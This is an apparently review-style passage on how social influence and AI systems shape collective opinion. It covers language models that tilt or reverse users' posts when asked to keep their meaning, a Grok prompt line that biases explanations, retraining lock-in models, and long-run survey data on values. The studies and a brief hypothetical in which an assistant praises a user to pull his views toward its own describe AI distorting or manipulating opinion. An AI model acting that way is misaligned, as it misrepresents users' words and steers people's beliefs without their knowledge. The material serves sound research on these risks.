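In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how people change their factual guesses when they can see other people's. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each group answered six questions to which few people know the exact answer, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Every student answered each question five times, alone at a computer, and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everybody's guesses for two others, and nothing for the remaining two.

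Seeing other people's guesses made the students' own guesses much more alike, but it didn't significantly improve the group's combined estimate. Both can happen at once because, for any set of guesses,

average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the guesses

where all three are squared distances. Suppose the truth is 50 and two people guess 30 and 50. Their squared errors are 400 and 0, or 200 on average. The group's average is 40, which has a squared error of 100, and the spread around 40 is also 100. If both people then move to 40, the spread falls to 0 and the average individual error to 100, but the group's error is still 100.

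The students' convergence was also misleading. As their guesses moved closer together, the true answer ended up nearer the edge of them, so the guesses became a worse guide to it. Yet the students became more confident. The group's error did fall slightly when they saw the average, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to the kind of question. On the murder question, most first guesses were too low, but a few were so high that the average was 838, against a true number of 198. Seeing such a high average pulls low guesses up towards the truth.

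Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on who can see whose guesses. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, where everyone has similar influence, a centralized network, where one person's guesses reach many others, or a control group. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones.

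Suppose the truth is 50, and three people guess 50, 60 and 80, an average of 63.3. If each moves halfway to the average, the average stays the same. But if the person who guessed 50 has good reason to be sure and doesn't move, the average falls to 61.1, closer to the truth. If instead the people who guessed 50 and 60 see only the guess of 80, and each moves halfway towards it, the average rises to 71.7.

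*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in all and found that the effect of social influence depends on how people's first guesses are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) points out that if the first guesses share a bias, discussion gathers them more tightly around the wrong value.

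These findings are only partly reassuring about values. In the example, discussion helps because the person who is right is also the least willing to move. This need not hold for values, since a convert to a cult may hold his new values more firmly than anyone else holds theirs. An AI model that millions of people consult also resembles the person at the centre of a centralized network. Lorenz and colleagues presume that people follow one another even more when a question has no correct answer, but their experiment didn't test this.

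### AI that edits what people write to each other

Some AI tools change or explain what people write to each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button that rewrote a member's draft post, and X has one that asks Grok to explain somebody else's post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models preserve an opinion when they rewrite it. They gave nine models short texts for and against 13 contested topics and asked them either to improve a post or to turn an argument into one. The instructions told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

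Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical texts from each side. On the original texts, its scores matched the existing labels for about 87% of posts and 90% of arguments.

Sometimes the new version took the opposite side. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

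| Topic | Gemma: against became in favour | Gemma: in favour became against | Luna: against became in favour | Luna: in favour became against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

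If the reversals had only been random errors, they would have gone both ways about equally often, as they did for posts about Trump. Some reversals came from misreading a post's tone. One post expressed mock alarm about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model from the French company Mistral rewrote it as a sincere warning with a hashtag calling for climate action.

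A writer would probably notice a reversal and reject it, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left these cases out of their main analysis. The remaining rewrites stayed on the writer's side, but on the six topics with social media posts, Gemma 3 12B still shifted the posts against atheism and in favour of the other five. Polished wording might make any post sound more definite, but that alone wouldn't favour one side, because the researchers used equal numbers of posts from each.

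Models from different companies tilted posts in much the same directions, which fits the other evidence that their leans are similar. The researchers also asked each model for its own statement on each topic, and these statements only moderately predicted the tilt (a correlation of 0.41). For example, the models' statements about atheism were favourable, but the models tended to tilt posts against it. Tests like the *Washington Post*'s, which record how a model answers political questions, could therefore miss how it tilts other people's posts.

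No people took part in this experiment, and software judged the tilt. The results show what the models write, but not how many users would accept the new version. Writers tend to reject suggestions they disagree with, which would remove the crudest distortions but probably not a small change in strength.

### The amplification formula

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when edited posts circulate. They adapted a 1990 model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which other researchers have tested in experiments with people. Each person starts with an original opinion xᵢ(0) and forms a new one in every round:

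xᵢ(t + 1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼyⱼ(t)

The weight λ is the person's stubbornness, or how much they hold to their original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to neighbour j, and the shares add up to 1. The last term, yⱼ(t), is the neighbour's opinion as it appears after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version,

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

where m is the share of the original opinion that editing keeps (not the effective number of people, as earlier) and ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral. Editing pulls every post part of the way towards ν.

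The ten people in the earlier example gave answers that average 40.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. If m is 0.8 and ν is 55.5, a single edit tilts the average post by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 40.5 + 0.7 × 43.5 = 42.6. People then write posts that express their new opinions, and the AI tilts those posts as well. The average rises to 43.8, then 44.4, and settles at about 45.3, so the 3-point tilt in posts eventually shifts opinions by about 4.8 points.

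The final average X follows from the condition that it no longer changes from one round to the next. If X₀ is the original average,

X = λX₀ + (1 − λ)[mX + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for X − X₀ and dividing by the one-off tilt, (1 − m)(ν − X₀), gives the amplification factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, this is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, and that one unchanging AI edits every post in the same way.

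| Stubbornness (λ) | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The factor exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which can't happen if people give at least half the weight to their original opinion. The factor is larger when the editing is gentler, because more of each neighbour's shift then reaches the reader. But gentler editing also produces a smaller tilt for a given ν, and the average can never move past ν. In the example, the average moves about a third of the way to ν.

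The result therefore depends mainly on λ, which Tsirtsis and colleagues chose for their examples and didn't measure. The Facebook trials found no measurable change in political attitudes, which suggests that stubbornness about politics may be high. If λ is 0.9, the 3-point tilt shifts the average by 0.3 points. The model also assumes that readers take edited posts at face value, but someone who recognizes a chatbot's style might discount what the post seems to say.

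### People who never use the AI

In this model, editing changes what readers see but not the writer's own opinion. People who never use the AI therefore shift as much as people who do, if they read the same posts. A trial that compared users with non-users in the same network would find no difference, even if the tilt had moved both groups by 4.8 points. In the earlier notation, the direct effect d would be zero and the whole shift would be s, the effect of living among people who use the system.

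The shift can also leave the differences between people unchanged. If all ten people pay equal attention to everyone, discussion without AI shrinks the gap between the lowest and highest answers from 58 points to 17.4 and leaves the average at 40.5. Adding AI editing raises the average to 45.3, but the gap is still 17.4.

The bias can be amplified even if some people don't use the AI. Suppose a random 60% of people use it and everyone has the same influence. The average tilt across all posts falls from 3 points to 1.8, but the population still shifts by about 3.3 points, more than two-thirds of the shift when everyone uses it.

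### Simulations on real networks

In real networks, however, some accounts have enormous audiences and some people are more stubborn than others, so Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower connections, as well as on smaller Facebook and larger Google Plus networks. They replaced the simple editing formula with the tilts they had measured for Gemma 3 12B, gave each simulated user an original opinion and ran each simulation for 100 rounds.

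In one simulation about abortion, 40% of users started out in favour. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion, but it became more favourable as the share of users who edited their posts with AI increased. Across topics, a stronger tilt in the edits was associated with a larger shift in the final average.

When 60% of users edited their posts on abortion with AI, opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average one-off tilt, the highest ratio among many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would need a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, with people taking at least nine-tenths of their opinion from their feeds. A ratio can also be high because the one-off tilt is tiny. Measured in points, the shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

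The network and the tilts in these simulations come from real data, but the users' opinions and the way they respond to one another don't. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the effect on a network requires a large study of real users on a platform.

### One line in Grok's instructions

A tool that explains posts can bias what readers take from them without changing the posts. X publishes the prompt behind its "Explain this post" button, so it is possible to find out which instruction causes a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues used that prompt to have Grok explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok gave three short claims about each post in each of five runs, for 1,170 claims in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

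For posts that supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers to the same post, the estimated difference in support was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The difference came mainly from the guideline that called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions). Without it, Grok no longer favoured either side to a statistically significant degree. The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016 and relied on another AI model as the judge. It didn't test whether the explanations changed any reader's mind.

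Gemma's edits tilted towards abortion rights and Grok's explanations tilted against them, so models from different companies don't necessarily lean the same way. In the model's terms, an instruction like this changes ν for everyone who presses the button. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law would prevent it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, but it is unclear whether courts would count a biased edit or explanation as such a risk if it contains nothing false.

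### When new models learn from people influenced by old ones

The editing model assumes the AI stays the same, but companies regularly release new versions. These learn from recent text and from people's ratings of earlier answers, and earlier versions may have influenced both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lead to lock-in, in which a population settles on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

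Retraining can amplify a bias when people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she thinks a new medicine works. The company trains its next model on conversations like hers, and the new model tells her that the medicine works. If she takes this for an independent opinion, she becomes more confident, although she has only heard her own view repeated. Her stronger statement then goes into the next round of training.

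Qiu and colleagues model n users and one AI who all try to estimate the same quantity. Every user keeps receiving new evidence that is noisy but right on average. Let g be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief, and h the weight each user gives to the AI's. Confidence that travels from the AI to the users and back returns multiplied by

n × g × h

If this product is less than 1, the echo fades. At 0.9, the same evidence counts 10 times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), so people are far too confident, but their beliefs still approach the truth as new evidence arrives. If the product is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of settling on the truth is zero. For example, with 100 users and weights of 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 50 round trips an early error carries about 14,000 times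 its original weight.

A hundred users and an AI need only give each other weights above 0.1 to meet the condition, but those weights probably shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people don't trust a poll of millions in proportion to its size. If the AI simply averages its users, the weight it gives each one, g, is 1/n, and the product is h. Lock-in then happens only if people give the AI's stated belief more weight than their own. Lock-in also depends on people not realizing that the AI learned from them, and fact-checking or a model's independent sources of knowledge would weaken it.

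The model's users recover from early mistakes because each keeps measuring the quantity for themselves. The threshold matters less for values if there is no similar steady supply of outside evidence about them. It isn't clear what evidence would correct someone who has come to care less about fairness.

### Evidence for the retraining loop

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with different opinions on a topic. Another copy played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and sent them a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on a position close to one extreme, about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

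Plain averaging would have drawn them to the middle, so something else was moving them. It may have been the model's own bias, since the same model played every part. Either way, simulations in which language models play people and follow instructions about how much to trust an authority are weak evidence about how people behave.

To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models over a year on an independent website. They extracted the ideas users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas near the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Users' messages count as diverse if two ideas picked at random tend to lie far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

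If retraining narrows people's ideas, diversity should begin to fall faster when the website switches to a newer version of a model. The trend did turn downward at all three switches with data. With other measures of diversity, the results mostly held for two of the versions and were mixed for the third. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-related ideas fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5.

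These data show a change in what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed. People may also use a newer model version for different tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The analysis doesn't follow any opinion from users into a model's training and back to users. Even if the loop is real, a fall in diversity doesn't show whether the average moved.

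### Joining the two loops

Retraining could add to the effect of editing on the ten people. Suppose each new model learns from their posts, but something else in its training always leaves its neutral point 15 points above their current average. By a rough calculation, the first model raises the average by 4.8 points, the second brings the total rise to 6.3, and the rise eventually settles at 7 points.

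The shift stops there only because people keep returning to their original opinions. If children grew up with the shifted average as their starting point, the process could begin again.

Retraining could also reduce the tilt. If each new model's neutral point were the average of what people currently write, the average would drift back to 40.5. Retraining therefore amplifies an error only when something keeps pushing in the same direction, such as the preferences of the people who rate answers, or when people mistake their own echoed opinions for independent evidence. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention a 2026 model by Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner that also includes a social network and an AI that learns from the opinions it has changed.

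### Which steps researchers have measured

The chain from a small tilt to a large shift has several links, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI tilts the posts it edits | Measured for nine models, with software as the judge |
| Writers accept the tilted version | Measured for writing assistants with a deliberate slant, but not for these edits |
| Readers' opinions move towards edited posts | Modelled, though other kinds of AI text have moved readers |
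| Readers pass on the shift, and AI tilts it again | Modelled |
| New models absorb opinions that older ones shaped | Modelled, with indirect evidence from WildChat |

The steps that turn a small error into a large one are the modelled ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test the retraining loop by randomly varying which model people get and following them for longer. Outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers, as Piccardi and colleagues did with feeds. As with the feed trials, neither experiment would fully capture the spread from person to person.

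## Whether opinions and values are becoming more alike

Researchers have asked people the same questions about politics and morals for decades, while cable television, the internet and social media spread. These surveys can show whether populations have shifted together or become more alike, but they can't alone show what caused a change.

### What each statistic can detect

As the earlier example of ten people showed, we can detect a common shift from the average of the answers and convergence from their spread. A third statistic, the gap between the averages of two groups such as political parties, shows whether those groups have polarized. Suppose the ten people belong to two parties. Members of party A answered 70, 62, 30, 28 and 12, and members of party B answered 58, 55, 49, 26 and 15.

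| Change | Average | Gap between lowest and highest | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 58 | 0.2 |
| Everyone moves up five points | 45.5 | 58 | 0.2 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 40.5 | 29 | 0.1 |
| Four people change party | 40.5 | 58 | 36.6 |

In the last row, nobody's opinion has changed, but the people who answered 70 and 62 have joined party B, and those who answered 26 and 15 have joined party A. Political scientists call this sorting, and it can make a country's citizens seem to have become more extreme.

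On yes-or-no questions, the average determines the spread, so a large shift in one direction can leave a country more divided. According to Baldassarri and Park, in *Was there a culture war?*, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 12.4% in 1988 to 59.4% in 2016. The chance that two Americans picked at random would disagree about it therefore rose from 22% (2 × 0.124 × 0.876) to 48%.

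### Values across countries

Many scholars once expected modern technology and global trade to make the world's cultures more like Western democracies. The World Values Survey can be used to test this expectation. In each of its seven waves between 1981 and 2022, researchers interviewed a new sample of adults in each participating country. Seventy-six countries took part more than once, with 406,185 respondents in total, and 40 questions about values appeared in every wave.

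Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. From the first wave to the last, the spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution and 61% on euthanasia. Answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa changed little.

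Some countries moved in opposite directions. In the first survey of each country, 39% of people in Australia and 32% in Pakistan named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. The average of the two countries hardly changed, from 35.5% to 33.5%, but the gap between them grew from 7 points to 31.

Elsewhere, countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average survey rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 49 to 74 in Canada and from 29 to 44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew from 20 points to 30, which counts as divergence, while the average of the two rose by 20. An AI that served that average would have changed its view substantially while the two places grew further apart.

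Over all 40 questions, countries diverged modestly. The typical distance between a country's average and the middle of the world's answers grew by about 0.3 points per wave on the same scale. Most of the growth came in the early waves, and 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s showed no clear increase after the 2000s. Neighbouring countries became more alike, and the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength. Disagreement among citizens of the same country rose in some countries and fell in others, with no general trend.

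These figures are good evidence that global media did not bring the world's values together in those forty years. A common cause could still have affected only one region, or affected every country but some more than others. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules for behavior in ordinary situations. The results suggest that some changes have been widespread. If such rules loosened in most societies, the world average moved even though societies still differ.

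### Groups that move together

In the United States, groups that disagree have often changed their opinions in the same direction. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro called this pattern "parallel publics" in *The Rational Public* (1992), which used survey questions repeated over many years. When Democrats became more supportive of a policy, Republicans usually did too. Coppock (2021), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, lists later research that found the same pattern in opinions on defence spending, crime, climate change and other subjects. The pattern is consistent with his experiments, in which a message moved opposed groups by similar amounts.

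The Lewinsky scandal is an unusually clear example of both parties' beliefs shifting in parallel. In April 1998, 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed President Clinton had had an affair. By the end of July, both figures had risen by 14 points. Clinton admitted to the relationship in August, so on this question both parties had moved towards the truth.

Opinion on same-sex marriage followed the same pattern over a longer period. The Pew Research Center tracked support in 25 groups of Americans, defined by party, ideology, religion, church attendance, race, generation and sex. Between 2001 and 2019, support rose in all 25, by about 1.7 percentage points a year on average. It rose by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew by 12 points even though both moved in the same direction.

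Baldassarri and Park tested how common such trends are by comparing how Democrats and Republicans changed on 78 questions that two long-running American surveys asked repeatedly between 1972 and 2016. On economic and civil rights questions, the parties moved apart while the national average mostly stayed the same. For example, about 32% of Americans thought in both 1972 and 2016 that the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living. But between 1972 and 2012, support rose from 39% to 47% among Democrats and fell from 20% to 13% among Republicans.

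Among the moral questions with a statistically clear trend, 93% moved in a liberal direction, compared with 38% of the economic questions. Democrats usually moved first and Republicans followed. Baldassarri and Park warn that researchers can mistake this for polarization, because the gap between the parties widens while Democrats are moving and closes only when Republicans catch up. The table gives an invented example in which both parties adopt a new view along the same S-shaped curve, with Republicans ten years behind.

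| Year | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 3% | 4 points |
| 10 | 27% | 5% | 16% | 22 points |
| 20 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 46 points |
| 30 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 22 points |
| 40 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 4 points |

Over the full period, nearly everyone moves to the same position. A researcher with data for only the first twenty years would report fast-growing polarization, while one with data for only the last twenty would report convergence.

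American opinions on job discrimination against gay people split by party and then largely converged. In the late 1980s, half of Americans favoured laws against it, with no difference between the parties. Support grew among Democrats during the 1990s but not among Republicans, whose support grew later. By 2012 the gap had nearly closed, and four-fifths of Americans favoured such laws.

The S shape suggests that converts influence others, directly or through the media. If people came to a new view independently, the number of new converts each year would be greatest at the start, when the most people are left to convert. Instead, growth starts slowly and then speeds up. An outside influence that grew stronger every year could produce a similar curve, but people's opinions would not be independent in that case either.

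Abortion is the main exception. Average opinions in the two parties were almost identical until the late 1980s and have moved apart since. Coppock points out that part of this may be sorting, in which opponents of abortion became Republicans without changing their minds about abortion. The surveys can't rule this out because they interview different people each time.

### Cultural distance between American groups

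Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, compared Americans' opinions, what they watch, read, buy and name their children, and how they spend their time. They defined the cultural distance between two groups as how accurately a computer can guess a person's group from this information. If the computer is right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss, the groups are indistinguishable.

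If the computer knows only whether each of the ten people answered above or below 40, and guesses party B for the high answers, it is right for six of them. After the four people change party, it is right for all ten. If everyone's answer rose by five points, the computer would be just as accurate once it had learned the new dividing line, so cultural distance doesn't measure a common shift.

The measure also ignores how different two choices are. In Bertrand and Kamenica's example, most members of one group drink vodka, most of another drink Sprite and most of a third drink 7 Up. The computer can tell the Sprite drinkers from the 7 Up drinkers as easily as from the vodka drinkers.

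Their data cover periods of different lengths, and include about 1,000 yes-or-no answers a year about magazines, television programmes and films, and more than 7,000 about products. Bertrand and Kamenica compared rich and poor people, men and women, white and non-white people, liberals and conservatives, and people with more and less education. Most of these pairs were about as far apart at the end as at the beginning. There were three main exceptions:

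- Men and women came to spend their time more similarly between 1965 and 1995, after which the difference stayed the same.
- The social attitudes of liberals and conservatives moved further apart between 1976 and 2016, as did those of rich and poor people to a lesser extent.
- White and non-white people diverged in what they buy.

The headline findings are the same in the version that Bertrand and Kamenica published in 2023.

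This stability is surprising because the range of things to watch and buy grew greatly. Bertrand and Kamenica note that when a country has only one television channel, all groups have to share it. More channels could drive groups apart by giving each its own programmes, or make them harder to tell apart if people choose by personal taste rather than group membership. Bertrand and Kamenica's results suggest that neither happened on a large scale, but they don't show whether all the groups moved together or whether people within each group became more alike.

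### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average views can change because people change their minds or because young people with different views replace older people who die. If adults rarely change their minds, a television channel or an AI model will have most of its lasting effect on people who grow up with it.

Let s be the share of adults whom new adults have replaced during some period, L the support for a policy among those who left, N the support among those who arrived, and Δ the change in support among people who were adults throughout. Then

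change in the average = s(N − L) + (1 − s)Δ

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 47 points between 1988 and 2016. An adult life lasts roughly 60 years, so about 47% of adults in 2016 would have reached adulthood after 1988. The replacement of older adults by these newcomers could explain the whole rise only if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every newcomer supported it. With more realistic guesses of 10% support among those who died and 75% among newcomers, replacement accounts for about 31 points. The other 16 would have to come from people who were adults throughout and changed their minds, which would mean support within that group rose by about 30 points.

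The Pew data also show that many people changed their minds. Support rose within every generation, including those born in 1928–1945, 1946–1964 and 1965–1980. Everyone in these three generations was an adult by 2001, so the rise within them could not have come from younger people reaching adulthood. Deaths may have removed more opponents than supporters, but probably not enough to explain the rise in all three.

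This seems to be unusual. For Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the evidence was a survey that interviewed the same Americans three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 3 in the first interview and 5 in the second. If she has really changed her mind, the best guess for her third answer is 5. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the best guess is the average of the two, 4. Kiley and Vaisey estimated which kind of guess worked better for each question, with the formula

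expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ of 1 means changes last, and a φ of 0.5 means they don't. β measures how consistent people's answers are overall, and α is a constant shared by everyone.

Most changes in people's answers were temporary or were errors in reporting an opinion. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger adults, in public behaviour such as joining a party or attending church, and on issues that receive a lot of attention. A different statistical method, applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, gives even stronger evidence that most adults' answers reflect views they formed before adulthood.

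But Kiley and Vaisey's method can't detect a shift that moves everyone alike, as they acknowledge. If all respondents become one point more favourable to something between interviews, the constant α absorbs the change. Their finding is therefore that adults seldom make lasting changes relative to one another, and only the average can show whether they have all moved together. The average hardly moved on most economic questions, so adults' views on those seem settled. It moved quickly on gay rights, which Kiley and Vaisey expected to be an exception because leading politicians changed their positions during those years.

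Four years may also be too short to detect slow changes. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six studies that followed people for much longer. He found strong evidence that adults' attitudes and values change lastingly as they go through life, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

If early life matters most, experiments on adults could miss a large part of a shared influence. Suppose an influence raises the answers of everyone who grows up with it by 10 points and has no effect on people who are already adults. An experiment on those adults would find nothing, but after 15 years, when about a quarter of adults had grown up with the influence, the national average would be 2.5 points higher, and after 60 years it would be 10 points higher. Early life can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mediaset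 affected Italians over 55 as much as it affected children.

### Homogenized writing and ideas

Since chatbots became popular, many researchers have studied whether people's writing is becoming more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews this work and concludes that AI is making language, perspectives and ways of reasoning more uniform.

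They trace the effect partly to how language models learn to predict text, which makes the models favour common phrases over rare ones. Suppose a fifth of people would open a condolence letter with the same phrase, and the rest in fifty different ways. A model that always offers the most likely opening would give everyone that phrase. Training a model to please human raters tends to reduce variety further.

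In an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), people in India and the United States wrote about subjects closely tied to their culture, such as food. According to the review, when the Indian participants wrote with AI, their essays became more like the Americans', with fewer references to rituals and shared symbols and more generic or Western descriptions.

The essays converged mainly because the Indian ones moved towards the American style. For example, suppose Indian essays started at 20 on a scale of style and American essays at 80. If only the Indian essays moved, to 50, the gap would halve and the average would rise from 50 to 65. This kind of convergence includes a common shift because only one side moves. Sourati and colleagues argue that AI generally pulls language towards the norms of wealthy English-speaking countries.

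Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but that the ideas differed less from person to person. The review cites Doshi and Hauser (2024) for the same point. Participants also felt less ownership of ideas they had developed with ChatGPT. Dang and colleagues (2023) found that people tended to pick from the model's suggested continuations instead of writing their own instructions, which would help explain why their texts resembled one another.

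An earlier paper by Sourati and colleagues found signs of the same trend outside experiments, with writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers becoming less varied. The causes are harder to establish than in an experiment, because writing styles change for many reasons.

Much of the evidence in the review concerns text that models wrote on their own, which shows what people would read but not how they would change. The experiments with people mostly compare texts produced with and without AI on a single occasion. They don't show whether people who have used AI for a year write or think more alike after they stop using it. Sourati and colleagues list such long-term studies among the research still missing.

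### Why similar wording does not show similar values

People can use the same words to argue for opposite policies. When Senator Rand Paul proposed a single income tax rate in 2015, he argued mainly that it would be fair. Opponents also appeal to fairness, because they think rich people should pay a higher share. An AI that improved both sides' letters might give them the same structure and key words, but the writers would still vote against each other.

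The review points out that computers can guess who wrote a text from clues to the writer's age, sex, personality and background, but that their guesses get worse when AI has rewritten the text. If two groups began to write all their messages with AI, researchers using Bertrand and Kamenica's definition could therefore be misled into thinking the groups had moved closer together, even if neither had changed its beliefs.

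A researcher who compares only wording could also miss a change in opinion. Slanted writing assistants moved the opinions even of people who accepted none of their suggestions.

Homogenized writing is still a problem for an AI that learns what people want from what they write. If everyone's messages pass through a few assistants, the AI would underestimate how much people disagree and mistake the assistants' common phrases for shared convictions. Asking people to rate specific choices would avoid some of this error, because a rating has no wording for an assistant to change.

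### Surveys since chatbots became common

Most of the records described above end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The World Values Survey data run to 2022, Pew's figures on same-sex marriage to 2019 and Bertrand and Kamenica's to 2016. Data from the American National Election Studies run to 2024 and show that groups of citizens with similar political views have moved further apart since 1988, but mainly from 2008 to 2020, before chatbots could have contributed.

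So far, no survey record appears to isolate the effect of AI on opinions or values. The first difficulty is that the effect may be too small for most surveys to detect. Suppose half of a country's adults use chatbots, and this has raised the share of them who answer yes to some question by 2 percentage points. The national share has then risen by 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change between two surveys, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each, but many national surveys interview one or two thousand.

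A larger survey could detect the change but not show what caused it. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.7 points a year without chatbots, so a shift of 1 point over several years could easily have another cause. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't wouldn't settle the question, because the two groups may already differ, as Fox News viewers differ from everyone else. Researchers can't solve this problem as they did for television, because chatbots became available to most of the world within months.

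A more promising design would follow the same people for years and ask them one set of questions on which the main AI models lean the same way and another on which they don't. If AI is changing opinions, heavy users should move further than light users toward the models' position on the first set, but should not shift more than light users on the second. Comparing the two sets would cancel out any differences between heavy and light users that affected both sets equally. It would also cancel out any influence that had already spread from heavy users to light ones, making the estimate too low by that amount.

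## Telling corruption from learning, and recovering uncorrupted values

Surveys and experiments can show that many people's views have moved in the same direction, but not whether those people were misled or learned something. After cable television reached villages in rural India, women there said it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in fewer situations than before. Few people would want an AI to remove that change when it averages people's values, so an AI that serves those average values needs some way to tell harmful changes from improvements.

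A record of people's preferences can't distinguish learning from corruption because, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out, it shows what they choose but not why. One man may stop supporting long prison sentences because he met a prisoner who turned out to be innocent, and another because his AI assistant praised him whenever he moved towards its view, yet their new ratings would be the same.

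Rejecting every change in people's values would be no safer. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that had resisted all change since 1988 would still be acting on the views on same-sex marriage that Americans held then.

### Why the average can't judge its own changes

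*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines proposals to have AI follow the combined values of a society, including coherent extrapolated volition. The designers of such a system have to decide who counts as a member of society, how to find out what each member values and how to combine the answers. Anyone who wants a different result can try to interfere with any of these steps. The table gives examples, mostly Baum's.

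| What the result depends on | Interference while designers build the system | Interference once it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill rivals, or frighten them away from voting |
| How it learns people's values | Ask loaded questions | Spread propaganda, or force rivals to assimilate |
| How it combines them | Draw group boundaries that favour one side | None (Baum treats a hacked count as a change to the design) |

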